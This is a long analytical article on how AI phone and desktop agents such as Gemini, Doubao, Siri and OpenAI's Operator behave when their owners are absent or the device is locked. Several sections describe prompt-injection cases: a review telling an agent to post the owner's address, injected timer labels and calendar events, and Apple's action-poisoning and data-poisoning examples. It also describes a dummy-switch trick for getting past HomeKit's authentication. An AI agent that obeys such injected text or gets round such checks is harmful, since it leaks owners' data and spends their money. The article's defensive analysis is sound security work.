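The screen lock offers no protection when a child borrows an already unlocked phone to play a game. The child could have opened the grocery app even without an agent, but the agent may now show them a full cart and a payment request. If the shop has a saved card and requires no further check, one tap could place the order. The child could also tap "Stop task & open app" without understanding the warning.

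The agent's permission setting does not prevent this either. If the owner chose to always allow the assistant, the child can start another task without seeing a dialog. If the owner chose to be asked every time, whoever is holding the phone can approve the request. Android could close this gap by requiring a fingerprint or PIN before payment, even when the phone is unlocked, to verify who is approving the order.

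### Apps and keys with their own protection

Many banking apps require a fingerprint when they open or before they send money. The agent has a virtual touchscreen, keyboard and directional pad, but it can't provide a fingerprint, so it would have to stop and call the owner. This protects the account even when nobody is watching. The protection is weaker if the app requires a fingerprint only once and then leaves the user signed in, because the owner could unlock the app, start a task and pocket the phone, and the agent would not face another check.

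An app may also accept a code instead of a fingerprint. Android 17 makes many apps wait three hours before they can read text messages containing one-time passwords, but Bayton notes that assistant apps are exempt. An assistant with access to messages might therefore read a login code and type it in. Google says Gemini may ask the user to take control for a sign-in, which would prevent this if it works.

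Some apps rely on the phone's lock instead of having their own. A banking app might check whether the phone is locked and hide the balance if it is. Another change hosted by the e Foundation adds the number of the app's display to that check. Android could then report the phone as unlocked to an app on the agent's display while the owner sees a lock screen. The change doesn't determine what Android reports, but if Android does report the phone as unlocked, the app could show the agent a balance it would otherwise hide.

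App Lock would require a separate check to open any app the owner chose. Kellen reports that it returned in a November beta for Pixel phones and that Google plans a full release in the first quarter of 2027. If the owner locked the grocery app, a child with the unlocked phone would need the owner's fingerprint, face, PIN, pattern or password to open it normally.

App Lock's effect on an agent is less clear. If Android applies it to virtual displays, the agent would have to wait for the owner whenever it tried to open a locked app. Android might let the agent continue if the owner had unlocked the app before the session. The live view could also show a locked app's contents to someone who hasn't passed the app's check. To prevent this, Android would need to ask for the fingerprint before showing the live view or letting the user take control.

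The limits on work apps are clearer and apply whether or not the owner is watching. Bayton reports that Android 17 blocks agents by default from apps in a work profile, the separate area for an employer's apps on an employee's phone. On a phone that the employer fully manages, automation is on unless an administrator turns it off.

Encryption keys that work only while the phone is unlocked could give stronger protection. The always-unlocked flag concerns what a display shows, and its description does not mention encryption. A messaging app that uses such a key might therefore open on the agent's display but fail to decrypt its stored messages after the phone locks. Messages it had already decrypted could still be in memory or visible on the agent's display, where the agent could read them. To protect those, the developer would have to make the app clear them when the phone locks.

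### A restart in the middle of a task

A restart is the clearest case in which the lock stops the agent. Restarting shuts down Android's system process and the assistant, which removes the virtual display. Until the owner unlocks the phone, the grocery app's data normally stays encrypted and Android will not start a new session. If an update restarts the phone at midnight, an agent that was working behind the lock screen cannot continue while its owner sleeps.

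The restart doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. Milk it added to an online cart may still be there in the morning. Once the owner unlocks the phone, the assistant can request another session, without a new dialog if the owner has chosen to always allow it. If the assistant then repeats the task from the start without checking the cart, the owner may end up with two cartons of milk.

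### AOHP: hiding private data from the agent

On an always-unlocked display, an agent can read whatever the app shows, including a home address or card details. In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a modified version of Android that keeps the app available but hides the most sensitive information from the agent. Like Computer Control, AOHP runs apps on virtual displays, separate from the phone's physical screen.

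AOHP replaces private information with labelled placeholders before it reaches the agent. A placeholder can show that a field contains a home address, for example, without revealing the address. The real value stays in a protected store called a vault. To fill in a delivery form, the agent requests that a trusted part of the operating system insert the address. That software checks where the information came from, where it is going and why, and requests the user's approval if the rules require it. It also tracks copies of private data and anything derived from them, and records where they went.

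A product review might contain a prompt injection telling the agent to put the owner's address in a public comment. On an ordinary Android phone, an agent that has seen the address can type it. On AOHP, the agent has only a placeholder, and the operating system can refuse to insert the real address or ask the owner first. This protection works even if the injection completely fools the agent. It does much less against an injection telling the agent to buy a more expensive brand of milk, because that involves no private data. In that case, the owner has to notice the wrong item when confirming the purchase.

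Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on 30 tasks they designed for real apps. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the agent's average completion rate was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on standard Android. For the 11 tasks that the agent fully completed on both systems, total time fell from about 34 minutes to 19. AOHP saved time because the agent needed only 129 operations instead of 233, while each operation still took about nine seconds on average.

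The evidence for AOHP's security is thinner. Zhao and colleagues built a payment app, labelled its sensitive information, and ran five types of check, all of which AOHP passed. It hid account details, required consent for payments, and refused requests that its rules did not cover, while letting ordinary actions through. But most existing apps do not have these labels, so AOHP would have to detect private information in them itself. A test on one labelled app can't measure how often it would miss something.

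None of the five checks involved a locked phone or an owner who was away. If the owner is away, AOHP has to wait for their approval, just as Gemini does at checkout. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people need to understand approval requests without being constantly interrupted, and leave that problem for future work. If a system asked too often, the owner would have to keep returning to the phone and might start approving requests without reading them.

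## ByteDance's Doubao phone: an agent reported to work behind a locked screen

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, launched Doubao Phone Assistant on 1 December 2025, almost three months before Google announced similar screen automation for Gemini. The agent went on sale on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype from the phone maker ZTE. Scientific American reported that the phone would be available only in limited quantities and that ByteDance planned to license the assistant to other manufacturers. Owners could ask the assistant to order a takeaway, compare prices or reply to a WeChat message, according to China Daily (2025).

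Within days, several of China's most widely used apps blocked the assistant. The dispute that followed was partly about whether an agent should be allowed to carry out its owner's instruction without the owner present.

### How the assistant reads and taps

An ordinary Android app can't press buttons in another app unless the user turns on an accessibility service, a feature meant for people with disabilities. Doubao has deeper access because ZTE built it into the phone's operating system. With the right system permissions, software can take screenshots of other apps and send them touches that look like the owner's.

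Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarises the most detailed public description, a video analysis. This account is second-hand, and ByteDance disputes part of it. According to the summary, the assistant runs the target app on a virtual display with its own input, much as Gemini does. Every 3 to 5 seconds, the phone sends a picture of about 250 kilobytes to ByteDance's servers, which return a short command such as tap, type or swipe.

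At that rate, the phone would send 240 to 400 pictures of the owner's apps during a 20-minute task, or 60 to 100 megabytes. The agent would also need a connection throughout, so it would probably stall in an underground car park, whether or not the phone was locked.

According to the same video, the assistant reads images straight from graphics memory and can capture protected content, such as a bank's on-screen keyboard. ByteDance denied this on 13 December, saying that the assistant uses Android's normal screenshot function and respects the "secure" tag that apps put on windows to keep them out of screenshots (GMT8 Press, *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant*, 2025). Both sides could be partly right, since software can have a permission that it never uses.

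The secure tag works without anyone watching, so it is useful to an owner who has walked away, but it protects only the windows that an app's developer has marked. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a viral video, since removed, in which a user found their bank balance visible on the Doubao phone and on other devices signed in to Doubao. If the video was accurate, locking the phone might not have hidden the balance from someone holding one of those other devices.

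### What happens when the phone locks

Reviewers reported that the M153 kept working on a task after they locked the phone. ByteDance does not confirm this in its white paper on the assistant's privacy and security. It is technically plausible, because Android can keep a virtual display usable behind the lock screen and ZTE controls the phone's software.

Android phones can stay unlocked for a while after the screen goes off, so a dark screen doesn't prove that the phone is locked. For a convincing test, a tester could lock the phone, check that it requires a PIN, and then follow the task from another device. If the task were a grocery order, a second phone signed in to the same shopping account would show whether new items were still appearing in the cart.

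According to the white paper, which Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates into English, anyone who calls the assistant while the phone is locked must authenticate before it will carry out advanced operations or look up sensitive data. A colleague who picks up the phone therefore shouldn't be able to make it search the owner's messages. But ByteDance does not explain whether a task the owner started before locking the phone, such as a grocery order, continues, pauses or requires a new check.

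ByteDance promises to ask for explicit confirmation before operations that involve sensitive data. It promises a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk operations: permissions and privacy, financial transactions, system and device control, legal and compliance matters, irreversible operations, and health data. Because the list includes irreversible operations, the second confirmation could protect an absent owner from a non-refundable hotel booking as well as an unwanted payment. As with Gemini's confirmations, the assistant must first recognise such an action, and the white paper does not explain how it does so.

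Some of the other safeguards don't require anyone to be present. ByteDance filters the inputs and outputs of its cloud models to catch prompt injections and actions that depart from the user's request. The white paper gives no figures for how often the filter fails.

ByteDance describes specific controls for Global Memory, a feature that stores information about what the owner does on the phone. The status bar shows when it is recording, a switch in the Control Center turns it off, and viewing the records requires the lock-screen password. The white paper describes no comparable indicator or stop switch for a task in progress.

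It also bars sensitive personal information from the service's logs. This protects privacy, but an owner who comes back to find a wrong order would want to know which address the agent entered and which items it chose. ByteDance says users can view and delete their data, though it does not promise a step-by-step log of the agent's actions.

### The apps block the phone

WeChat is China's main messaging app and also handles payments and bookings, so losing access to it is a serious problem for a phone's owner. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that when M153 users tried to run WeChat through the assistant, it warned them of an abnormal login environment and logged them out. They add that two major banking apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, were also said to be blocking the agent. Some banking apps told users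 to close the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked the phone, as Sacks recounts.

On 5 December, ByteDance said it would limit automated operations that collect points or rewards in apps, further restrict the assistant in banking and payment apps, and suspend it in some competitive games. Without the limit on rewards, an agent could collect points all night while its owner slept. ByteDance also asked for clearer rules across the industry and objected to blanket bans that would deny users the right to use AI.

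Because the financial restriction stops the agent from operating banking apps, the agent can't transfer money from them, whether the owner is watching, asleep or the victim of a theft. It also can't help an owner who wants to make a bank transfer and is willing to watch every tap.

### Presence or prior authorisation

Sacks reports that banks complained they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A transfer request would come from the customer's own phone, in an app where the customer was already signed in. The bank would not know whether the request came from the customer, an agent the customer had left to do the job, or an agent following a scammer's instructions.

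ByteDance answered that the owner had authorised the action. Li Liang, a vice president of its Chinese video app Douyin, gave the example of an assistant that orders a taxi. It needs the owner's location, a map, a ride app and a means of payment, but Li considered this neither an intrusion nor a violation of privacy, because the owner had authorised the assistant to use them (心月, 2025, reporting for the Chinese news site Huanqiu).

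Legal opinion was divided. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar quoted by China Daily, considered an agent's access lawful if the user had explicitly authorised it and personal information was handled according to the rules. Months before the phone's release, the lawyer Yang Zijiang had argued that an agent's maker also needs permission from the companies whose apps it operates, and had raised the concern that agents could amount to unfair competition (韩, 2025, in *Legal Daily*).

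A locked phone is a hard test for both arguments. Suppose an owner asks for a hotel room in Chengdu on Friday for under 500 yuan, then locks the phone and goes into a meeting. Twelve minutes later, the agent finds a non-refundable room for 480 yuan. The owner did consent to a room at that price, so Li's argument has some force. But that consent didn't cover the refund terms, which the owner hasn't seen, and a friend may have sent a message cancelling the trip in the meantime.

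The apps' argument has a gap as well, because an owner can be present without having authorised what the agent does:

| Situation | Did the owner authorise the action? | Is the owner there? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner watches the agent book the room they asked for | Yes | Yes |
| The owner asks for a room, locks the phone and goes into a meeting | Yes, but earlier and in general terms | No |
| A child uses the owner's unlocked phone to order a toy | No | Perhaps in the same room |
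| A prompt injection makes the agent choose a dearer room while the owner watches | No | Yes |
| A thief snatches the unlocked phone and asks the agent to buy a gift card | No | No |

In all five situations, the app receives touches from the owner's phone in the owner's account. Requiring the owner to be present would prevent the booking during the meeting, which is the kind of errand people want to hand over. It would not stop the prompt injection unless the owner noticed the price. Relying on prior authorisation would allow the booking, but the phone would still need a way to tell the owner's commands from those of the child or the thief.

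The apps also blocked people who were watching the agent closely. Their developers could argue that they must treat every agent as risky because they can't tell whether anyone is watching it, which is reasonable as long as the phone doesn't provide any information about this. An app could be more selective if the phone reported that an agent was acting, whether the screen was locked, and when the owner had last used a fingerprint. For example, a hotel app might let an agent search from a locked phone but require a new fingerprint before accepting a non-refundable booking. The app would have to trust the phone's report, though, and the phone's maker may have a commercial interest in getting apps to accept the agent.

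App companies have commercial interests too. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warned in an SMU article that agents threaten apps' advertising income because people spend less time in the apps. Varakantham was also surprised that ZTE had granted system-level permissions without app developers' consent, and asked who is accountable for errors when the user has not explicitly approved an action. Apps probably block agents for both security and commercial reasons. If an app kept blocking them even after it could check for a recent fingerprint, security would be a less convincing explanation.

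### The NaviX Ultra and its rules for apps

ByteDance and ZTE followed up with a second-generation phone, the NaviX Ultra, which Nubia began selling on 16 September 2026 from 5,999 yuan. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) called it the first mass-market device with the consumer version of the assistant.

Users could leave the new version unattended for longer, since its makers say it can carry out tasks of several hundred steps lasting tens of minutes. According to 凤凰网科技's launch report, *努比亚NaviX Ultra发布* (2026), tasks can run silently in the background, and users can queue them or add to a request while the agent works. The company claims a success rate above 80%. If each task had exactly an 80% chance of success and failures were independent, all five tasks in a queue would succeed only about a third of the time.

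Nubia mainly uses a physical button with a fingerprint reader to check who is giving the orders. According to promotional text in 今日热点网's *努比亚NaviX Ultra核心AI功能发布* (2026), the assistant acts only if the person pressing the button is the owner. This should stop a child or a thief from starting a task with the button, but the phone also responds to spoken commands, and the fingerprint shows only who was there at the start. Nubia also advertises a lock-screen security policy but doesn't specify what a running task may do once the phone locks.

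Owners can also set tasks to start automatically at a certain time or place, which can separate the authorisation from the action by much more than 12 minutes. For example, someone might tell the phone to call a taxi whenever they leave the office after eight. Nubia has not said whether such a task would run on a locked phone. If it did, the phone could call a taxi weeks later, when the owner leaves at nine to have dinner next door. The owner would have authorised the rule but not that particular taxi.

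Nubia says the assistant asks the user to take over for high-risk actions. The Chinese technology site 智东西 tried the phone before its release and found that it could look up and book train tickets and reserve hotels, but left payment to the user (*5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？*, 2026). Most operations still relied on simulated taps.

快科技's *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026) reported that buyers could at first have the phone operate ByteDance's own apps but not the shopping apps Taobao, JD and Pinduoduo. One reason was a new set of rules from ByteDance, the Screen Automation Operation Declaration Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer declare in advance whether an agent may operate the app and which actions are off limits. Apps were closed to the agent for the first 30 days unless their developers agreed, and would be open by default after that.

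SAEP gives app companies a say, which they lacked in December 2025, but if a company doesn't respond within the 30 days, that counts as permission. A large bank will probably notice and object. The developer of a small clinic's booking app may never hear of the protocol, and an agent could then operate the app without the developer ever deciding whether to allow it.

The protocol, as reported, also does not address whether the owner is present. A shop can forbid an agent to place orders, but the ban would apply whether the owner is watching or has locked the phone. To treat these cases differently, a developer would need a way to permit an action only while the phone is unlocked, or only after a recent fingerprint check.

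The notice period was due to end in mid-October. IT之家's *第二代豆包手机”努比亚NaviX Ultra“内测实验室”计划即将开启* (2026) reported that Nubia would soon open a test programme for the phone's newest features and hold a livestream on 14 October. The announcement did not list the outside apps that would become available. The large shopping apps have shown they can block an agent regardless of what ByteDance's protocol allows, so changing the default might not be enough to give the agent access to them.

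### Other phone makers and Chinese law

Other phone agents in China raised the same concerns. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six smartphones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility permissions to operate apps and read everything on the screen without notifying users. They could see chat logs and bank card passwords. Some of the phones switched the permission off when a task ended, but others left it on after using it to hail a ride with the Didi app, according to Sacks's account of the study.

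Leaving the permission on is a poor choice for people who put their phones away after a task. The owner who called the taxi may think the agent has finished, when it still has the access it would need to read a banking app. An automatic switch-off protects owners even if they never check. The findings concern access and notice, and don't establish whether any of the six agents kept working after the phone locked.

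App makers have resisted other agents too. Sacks mentions that weeks before the Doubao launch, WeChat users reported that Tencent may have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting WeChat calls. Alipay instead offers its own portal, Zhixiabao, through which agents can reach services such as food delivery. A company that provides such a portal can tell when an agent is using it, so it could set separate rules for agents.

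Chinese law already covers much of the data involved, through the Personal Information Protection Law, the Data Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025. Lawyers quoted in the Chinese press that spring still saw grey areas for phone agents. Industry contacts told Sacks in December that regulators were watching how the Doubao phone was used before deciding whether to intervene. Nubia has since registered its agent model with the authorities, but the registration does not show what the agent may do while the phone is locked. So far, companies have largely decided for themselves whether the owner must be present, what notice to show and what record to keep.

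Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar, doubts that one-time consent can cover an agent whose use of data keeps changing. Wang proposes consent that users can adjust as the agent works, but warns that pop-ups become ineffective when there are too many.

Some of the most practical advice predates the Doubao phone. In *Science and Technology Daily*, 王 (2025) reported that the law lecturer Ren Longlong recommended users check their phone's privacy reports regularly and turn off password-free payment for agents. Many Chinese payment services let customers approve small purchases in advance, so they can check out without a password or fingerprint. An agent that failed to stop before paying could use this setting to complete a purchase while the phone was locked. Turning it off would block the payment until the owner came back.

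## Which actions Siri and Gemini may take on a locked phone

Apple and Google handle many requests on a locked phone by restricting individual actions, much as turning off password-free payment blocks one action without affecting the rest of an agent's work. A phone can offer an assistant separate actions, such as starting a timer or sending a message, and apply a rule to each. It can then allow the timer while locked but refuse to read out a message. An always-unlocked display, by contrast, gives an agent access to a whole app, including everything on its screens.

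### App intents and their three policies

Apple calls these separate actions app intents. *Dive into App Intents* (Gorbach, 2022) defines an app intent as a single, isolated piece of functionality that an app makes available to the rest of the system, such as creating a calendar event or placing an order. A grocery app might offer an intent that takes a product and a quantity and adds them to the cart. Siri could then pass "milk" and "2" to the app's code without reading or tapping the app's screen. People can also set up automations that run an intent without a new request each time.

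An assistant that works through app intents can do only what developers have written intents for. If a grocery app has no intent for changing the delivery address, a prompt injection can't make the assistant change it, but the owner can't delegate that task to the assistant either.

Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* lists three rules that a developer can apply to an intent:

- Always allowed: the intent can run at any time, including on a locked device.
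- Requires authentication: someone must authenticate before the intent runs.
- Requires local device authentication: someone must unlock the device that runs the intent.

The two stricter rules can give different results when a person makes a request on one device and another device carries it out. Suppose a runner unlocks an Apple Watch in the morning, later leaves a locked iPhone in a gym locker, and taps a button on the watch to order from a café. Apple explained when it brought these buttons to the watch that if the button comes from an iPhone app, the action runs on the iPhone. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) describes an unlocked watch as trusted until the wearer takes it off.

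If the café's intent requires authentication, the unlocked watch might be enough. If it requires local device authentication, the runner has to go back to the locker and unlock the iPhone. Apple's definitions don't mention watches, so this is an interpretation of their wording.

Apple's HomePod speaker has no screen for entering a passcode. For some requests, it sends a notification to the owner's iPhone and waits for authentication there, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Under Apple's older system for Siri actions, the speaker silently ignored a restricted request if the iPhone was locked, a developer reported in *Custom Siri Intents and HomePod*. This protected the owner, but someone who had asked for a taxi might not have realized that the request had failed.

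### Who chooses the policy

According to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, if a developer sets no policy, an app intent is always allowed, even on a locked device. A developer who never considers locked phones therefore gets the most permissive rule. Other developers want their intents to run on locked phones. In *App Intents vs. Lock Screen*, one asked whether customers could place an order from the lock screen "without any intervention", and an Apple engineer pointed to the policy setting.

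Apple keeps more control over the actions that Siri's AI model can choose by itself. To offer one, a developer adopts a schema, Apple's template for a common action such as deleting photos. According to *Secure your app* (2026), a session from Apple's developer conference, each schema has its own default policy, based on how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can make the policy stricter, but trying to weaken it causes an error that stops the app from building.

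The permissive default therefore matters most for custom intents without a schema, which people can run through shortcuts and automations. A café could, by choice or oversight, leave its custom ordering intent open to anyone holding the locked phone.

### Confirmations and Apple's risk check

Risky actions on a locked phone need both authentication, to show that the person present can unlock the device, and confirmation that someone wants that particular action.

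After Siri's model picks an intent and before the intent runs, Apple's system decides whether to ask the user for confirmation. As Apple described it, a separate component assesses the risk by combining fixed information about the action's side effects with the current state of the system. Deleting data, sending it elsewhere and changing shared content all raise the risk. If the overall risk is high, the intent runs only if the user confirms. Developers can also label items as shared or public so that the confirmation can warn someone who is about to delete a family album, according to *App Intents in iOS 27*.

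Because this check runs outside the model, a prompt injection that fools the model doesn't automatically get past it. Apple recommends that developers building their own agents also run checks outside the model. In its example, a fictional app for tea drinkers runs a few lines of ordinary code before every action the model requests. If the action is an order for tea, the code requires the user to confirm it first.

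Apple distinguishes two ways an injection can distort a request. In "action poisoning", the user asks for a summary of an email, but the model opens a malicious web page and sends the email's text to it. In "data poisoning", the model chooses the right action but gets the details wrong, for example by sending a message meant for the user's mother to an attacker. A confirmation that reads "Send this message?" would do little against data poisoning. It has to show the recipient, and the user has to notice that the recipient is wrong.

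Apple does not publish the level of risk that triggers a confirmation, and the level can change with the situation. According to a reply in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, developers can also configure confirmations and unlock requirements. An owner who gives Siri a task and leaves therefore can't be sure whether it will finish or stop to ask for confirmation.

### How an iPhone task can run for more than 30 seconds

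An app intent on an iPhone normally has up to 30 seconds to finish in the background. A screen-reading agent that pauses for 5 to 10 seconds between actions could manage only three to six taps in that time. An intent doesn't need the taps, so 30 seconds is plenty for adding milk to an online cart, though it may be too short for uploading holiday photos.

Apple's *LongRunningIntent* describes a type of intent that iOS 27 introduced for slower jobs. The developer puts the slow work inside a special function, and the system gives it more time as long as the app regularly reports progress. If the reports stop, the system can withdraw the extra time and end the task. Apple suggests using this for file operations, synchronising data and running AI models. The documentation gives no fixed maximum for the extra time, and Macs have no time limit even without this feature. An Apple engineer warned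 in *Handling Long-Running Background Actions and Network Sync in App Intents* that Siri may still limit how long it waits for a result.

The owner can follow the job without unlocking the phone, because the system turns the app's reports into a Live Activity, a small panel on the lock screen that updates itself. In Apple's *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework*, the panel for a photo upload includes a stop button. Apple does not specify whether that button works before the owner unlocks the phone.

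A task may take a moment to stop. In Apple's sample code, the app splits a file into 100 pieces and checks for cancellation before sending each one, so a piece already on its way may still arrive. Developers can add a second feature, CancellableIntent, which gives the app a short time to clean up, for example by deleting a partial upload. The app also receives the reason for stopping, such as a user cancellation or a timeout. This works well for files, but if a shop has already accepted an order, the app can undo it only if the shop allows cancellations.

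Like Gemini's chip, the progress bar doesn't show mistakes. The app supplies the numbers, so the bar would advance normally even if Siri chose the wrong album.

iOS checks authentication before an intent runs, so an owner can probably unlock the phone, start uploading an album and lock the phone again without ending the task. The upload might still fail partway through if the app's files have Complete Protection, because iOS discards the key needed to read them soon after the phone locks. LongRunningIntent extends only one action. If the owner also wanted Siri to message someone a link to the album, that would be a separate intent with its own authentication policy, and Siri might have to wait for another unlock.

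### What Gemini does behind the lock

Google gives owners two main switches for Gemini on the lock screen. One lets Gemini respond without an unlock, and the other lets it make calls and send texts. With the first switch on, anyone holding the phone can set a timer, pause a song, turn on the torch or adjust a smart thermostat, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. Google says requests that involve personal content, such as reading the owner's calendar, may still require an unlock.

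Google has expanded the list of requests Gemini may carry out on a locked phone. In 2025, the list covered general questions, calls and texts, smart devices, alarms, media, some phone controls and simple personal requests such as creating a reminder. The 2026 version adds directions from Maps, video summaries, and searches for hotels and flights. Gemini can also create events, notes and lists, and read and reply to messages in notifications.

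The newer page describes calls and texts as available "with user opt-in", a phrase missing from the older one. But both pages describe the same switch, so Google may have clarified the wording without changing the rule. The 2026 page also states that some features have age requirements and do not work on supervised accounts.

Gemini can create a calendar event on a locked phone but needs an unlock to read one. This rule makes sense if the main worry is a stranger learning the owner's plans, since adding an event doesn't reveal them. Gemini can also read messages in notifications without an unlock, which fits this reasoning less well. Google may consider this acceptable because many phones already show those messages on the lock screen. But some owners hide the text of their notifications, and Google does not explain whether Gemini will still read it aloud when someone asks.

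Google's page lists searching for hotels, but not booking them, as something Gemini can do on a locked phone. It doesn't mention payments, door locks or screen automation. The list only gives examples, so an omission doesn't prove that Gemini refuses an action.

### Sorting six actions by harm and reversibility

One way to judge these rules is to compare them with what they ought to be. This table covers six requests that someone other than the owner might make on a locked phone. The rules in the fourth column are based on how much the owner could lose from each request and how easily they could undo it. The last two columns show what is known about Siri and Gemini.

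| Action | Plausible harm | Can the owner undo it? | Sensible rule on a locked phone | Siri | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the torch | A flat battery | Yes, with a tap | Allow | Reported to work | Works |
| Set a timer | An alarm during a concert | Yes, if they notice it | Allow | Apple has not published the lock rule | Works |
| Read a message | A stranger learns a secret or a login code | No | Require an unlock | Reported to need an unlock | Works for messages in notifications |
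| Send a message | A friend sends money to a fraudster | Rarely, once someone has read it | Require an unlock, unless the owner accepts the risk | Possible through HomePod if the owner turns it on | Works if the owner opts in |
| Unlock a door | A burglary | The owner can lock the door again, but the burglar may be inside | Require an unlock and a confirmation | Needs authentication when requested through HomePod | Not listed |
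| Pay | Lost money | Sometimes, with a refund | Require an unlock and confirmation of the amount and recipient | Apple Cash transfers reported to need an unlock | Not listed |

The evidence for Siri is patchy and comes from users' descriptions, which may not match every version. A user in *siri asked me to unlock phone first* reported that torch requests work on a locked iPhone but requests for personal information do not. Another, in *Why does Siri require my iPhone to be unlocked first?*, said that reading messages and sending money with Apple Cash require an unlock.

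There is better support for the rule that Siri on HomePod can unlock a door only after the user authenticates on an iOS device. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* reported it from Apple's user guide. HomePod could not tell voices apart at the time, so without the rule a burglar might have unlocked a door by shouting the command through a window.

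For payments, Apple has a further safeguard called secure intent, a physical connection between a button and the Secure Enclave, the part of the device that protects its most sensitive keys. Apple says a user can confirm an action this way without involving the operating system. A prompt injection can't produce the button press, so this protection doesn't depend on how the AI model responds. It covers only payments that use the button. A café app that charges a card saved in the customer's account, for example, might not require it.

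Siri and Gemini generally allow the torch on a locked phone, which is sensible, and neither appears to let a stranger freely open doors or make payments. They differ most on messages. Hearing and answering texts by voice helps people who are cooking or driving with the phone out of reach, and they are much more common than thieves. But a message can't be made secret again once a stranger has heard it, so a separate switch for messages is a good idea, and Google would do better to also require an explicit opt-in for reading them.

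Strict rules that block harmless requests also give people a reason to loosen their phone's settings further than they should. In *Must unlock iPhone for HomeKit to turn on a light* (2026), a HomePod owner complained that Siri wouldn't switch on a lamp until the iPhone was unlocked. Another user suggested turning on access to Siri and home controls while the phone is locked, but the owner had already done so.

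### One label, many uses

The table treats each action as if it carried a fixed amount of risk, which can be misleading. Apple's example is creating a timer, an action that looks harmless. Its schema includes an optional text label, which the AI model fills in. A prompt injection could make the model write a malicious instruction there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the instruction enters the model's input again, perhaps during a task that gives the model access to something more valuable.

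For this reason, Apple does not exempt timers from confirmation altogether. Its risk check depends on the circumstances, such as what else the system is doing when the model sets the timer. An authentication policy is much cruder because it must either allow or block all timers on a locked phone, whether a timer is for pasta or has a label that contains an instruction.

A rule that permits sending texts from a locked phone permits both "Running ten minutes late" and "Please transfer the deposit to this new account," unless the system also checks the recipient and the words. Requiring an unlock for every text would stop a stranger from sending the second message, but the owner could no longer send the first while driving.

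Actions that are safe on their own can also be harmful in combination. Gemini's permission to create calendar events on a locked phone may be an example. A colleague could add an event whose description contains a prompt injection. The colleague can't see the calendar, but the owner's agent may read the event later, when the phone is unlocked and it can take more actions. Nobody has published a test of this attack on Gemini, and Google's filters might catch it. An attacker may not need the phone, since Apple points out that anyone can send a calendar invitation.

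Owners sometimes build such combinations themselves. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), a user was tired of unlocking an iPhone whenever they asked HomePod to open the garage, and had heard that a "dummy switch" could avoid this. The owner creates a pretend device, such as a lamp, and an automation that opens the garage when the lamp turns on. Asking Siri to turn on the lamp, a request that needs little protection, would then open the garage. If Apple's home software let that automation run without its own check, a stranger could open the garage with the same words.

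## OpenAI's two designs: pause when the user leaves, or work while the computer is locked

Apple and Google mostly restrict, action by action, what an assistant can do on a locked phone. OpenAI has tried broader rules in agents that operate web browsers and desktop computers rather than phones. It has documented these agents in detail, and they handle the user's absence in opposite ways. Its browsing agents paused on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching, while its Codex agent can operate a Mac after the screen locks and the owner can give it instructions from a phone.

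### Watch mode

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that ordered groceries, made reservations and ran other errands in a web browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* listed a safeguard called watch mode, which required users to supervise the agent closely on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services.

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. In a Gmail example, a warning suggested enlarging the view of Operator's browser and offered two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

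If a user walked away while Operator was ordering groceries, it could keep shopping until it needed an answer or a confirmation. If it was looking for a receipt in Gmail, it would stop when the user left. OpenAI's reason was that mistakes do more harm on some sites. In an email account, for example, an agent could accidentally share private information.

OpenAI kept watch mode when it gave Operator a newer model in May 2025, and again that July in ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research tools and direct connections to services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. If the agent read the user's email and then went to a clothes shop's website, the user had to keep watching. This was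 sensible because the agent could still reveal what it had read or follow a malicious instruction from the inbox.

However, the system card describes watch mode only for the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read email through a direct connection, and the same malicious message could apparently reach it that way without anyone having to watch.

OpenAI listed watch mode as a protection against prompt injections, the agent's own mistakes, and users who ask for something harmful. How it protects against harmful requests is less clear, since a user who wants the harm won't stop the agent. It may only slow abuse, because one person can't easily watch dozens of agents at once.

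### How software can tell that someone has left

Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, had a similar rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said that on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who watched carefully at all times. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, published a fuller explanation the day after the launch. An OpenAI statement reposted on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX said that the user had to keep the tab active or the agent would pause.

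| Product | Where watch mode applied | What counted as leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Certain sites, such as email | Becoming inactive, or navigating away from the page |
| ChatGPT agent | Sensitive contexts, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and then the rest of the task | Becoming inactive, or leaving the conversation in ChatGPT |
| Atlas | Specific sites, such as those of financial institutions | Moving away from the tab |

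These are rough signs of attention. A user who reads closely without touching the mouse may count as inactive, and one who leaves the tab open and looks at a phone may count as present for a while.

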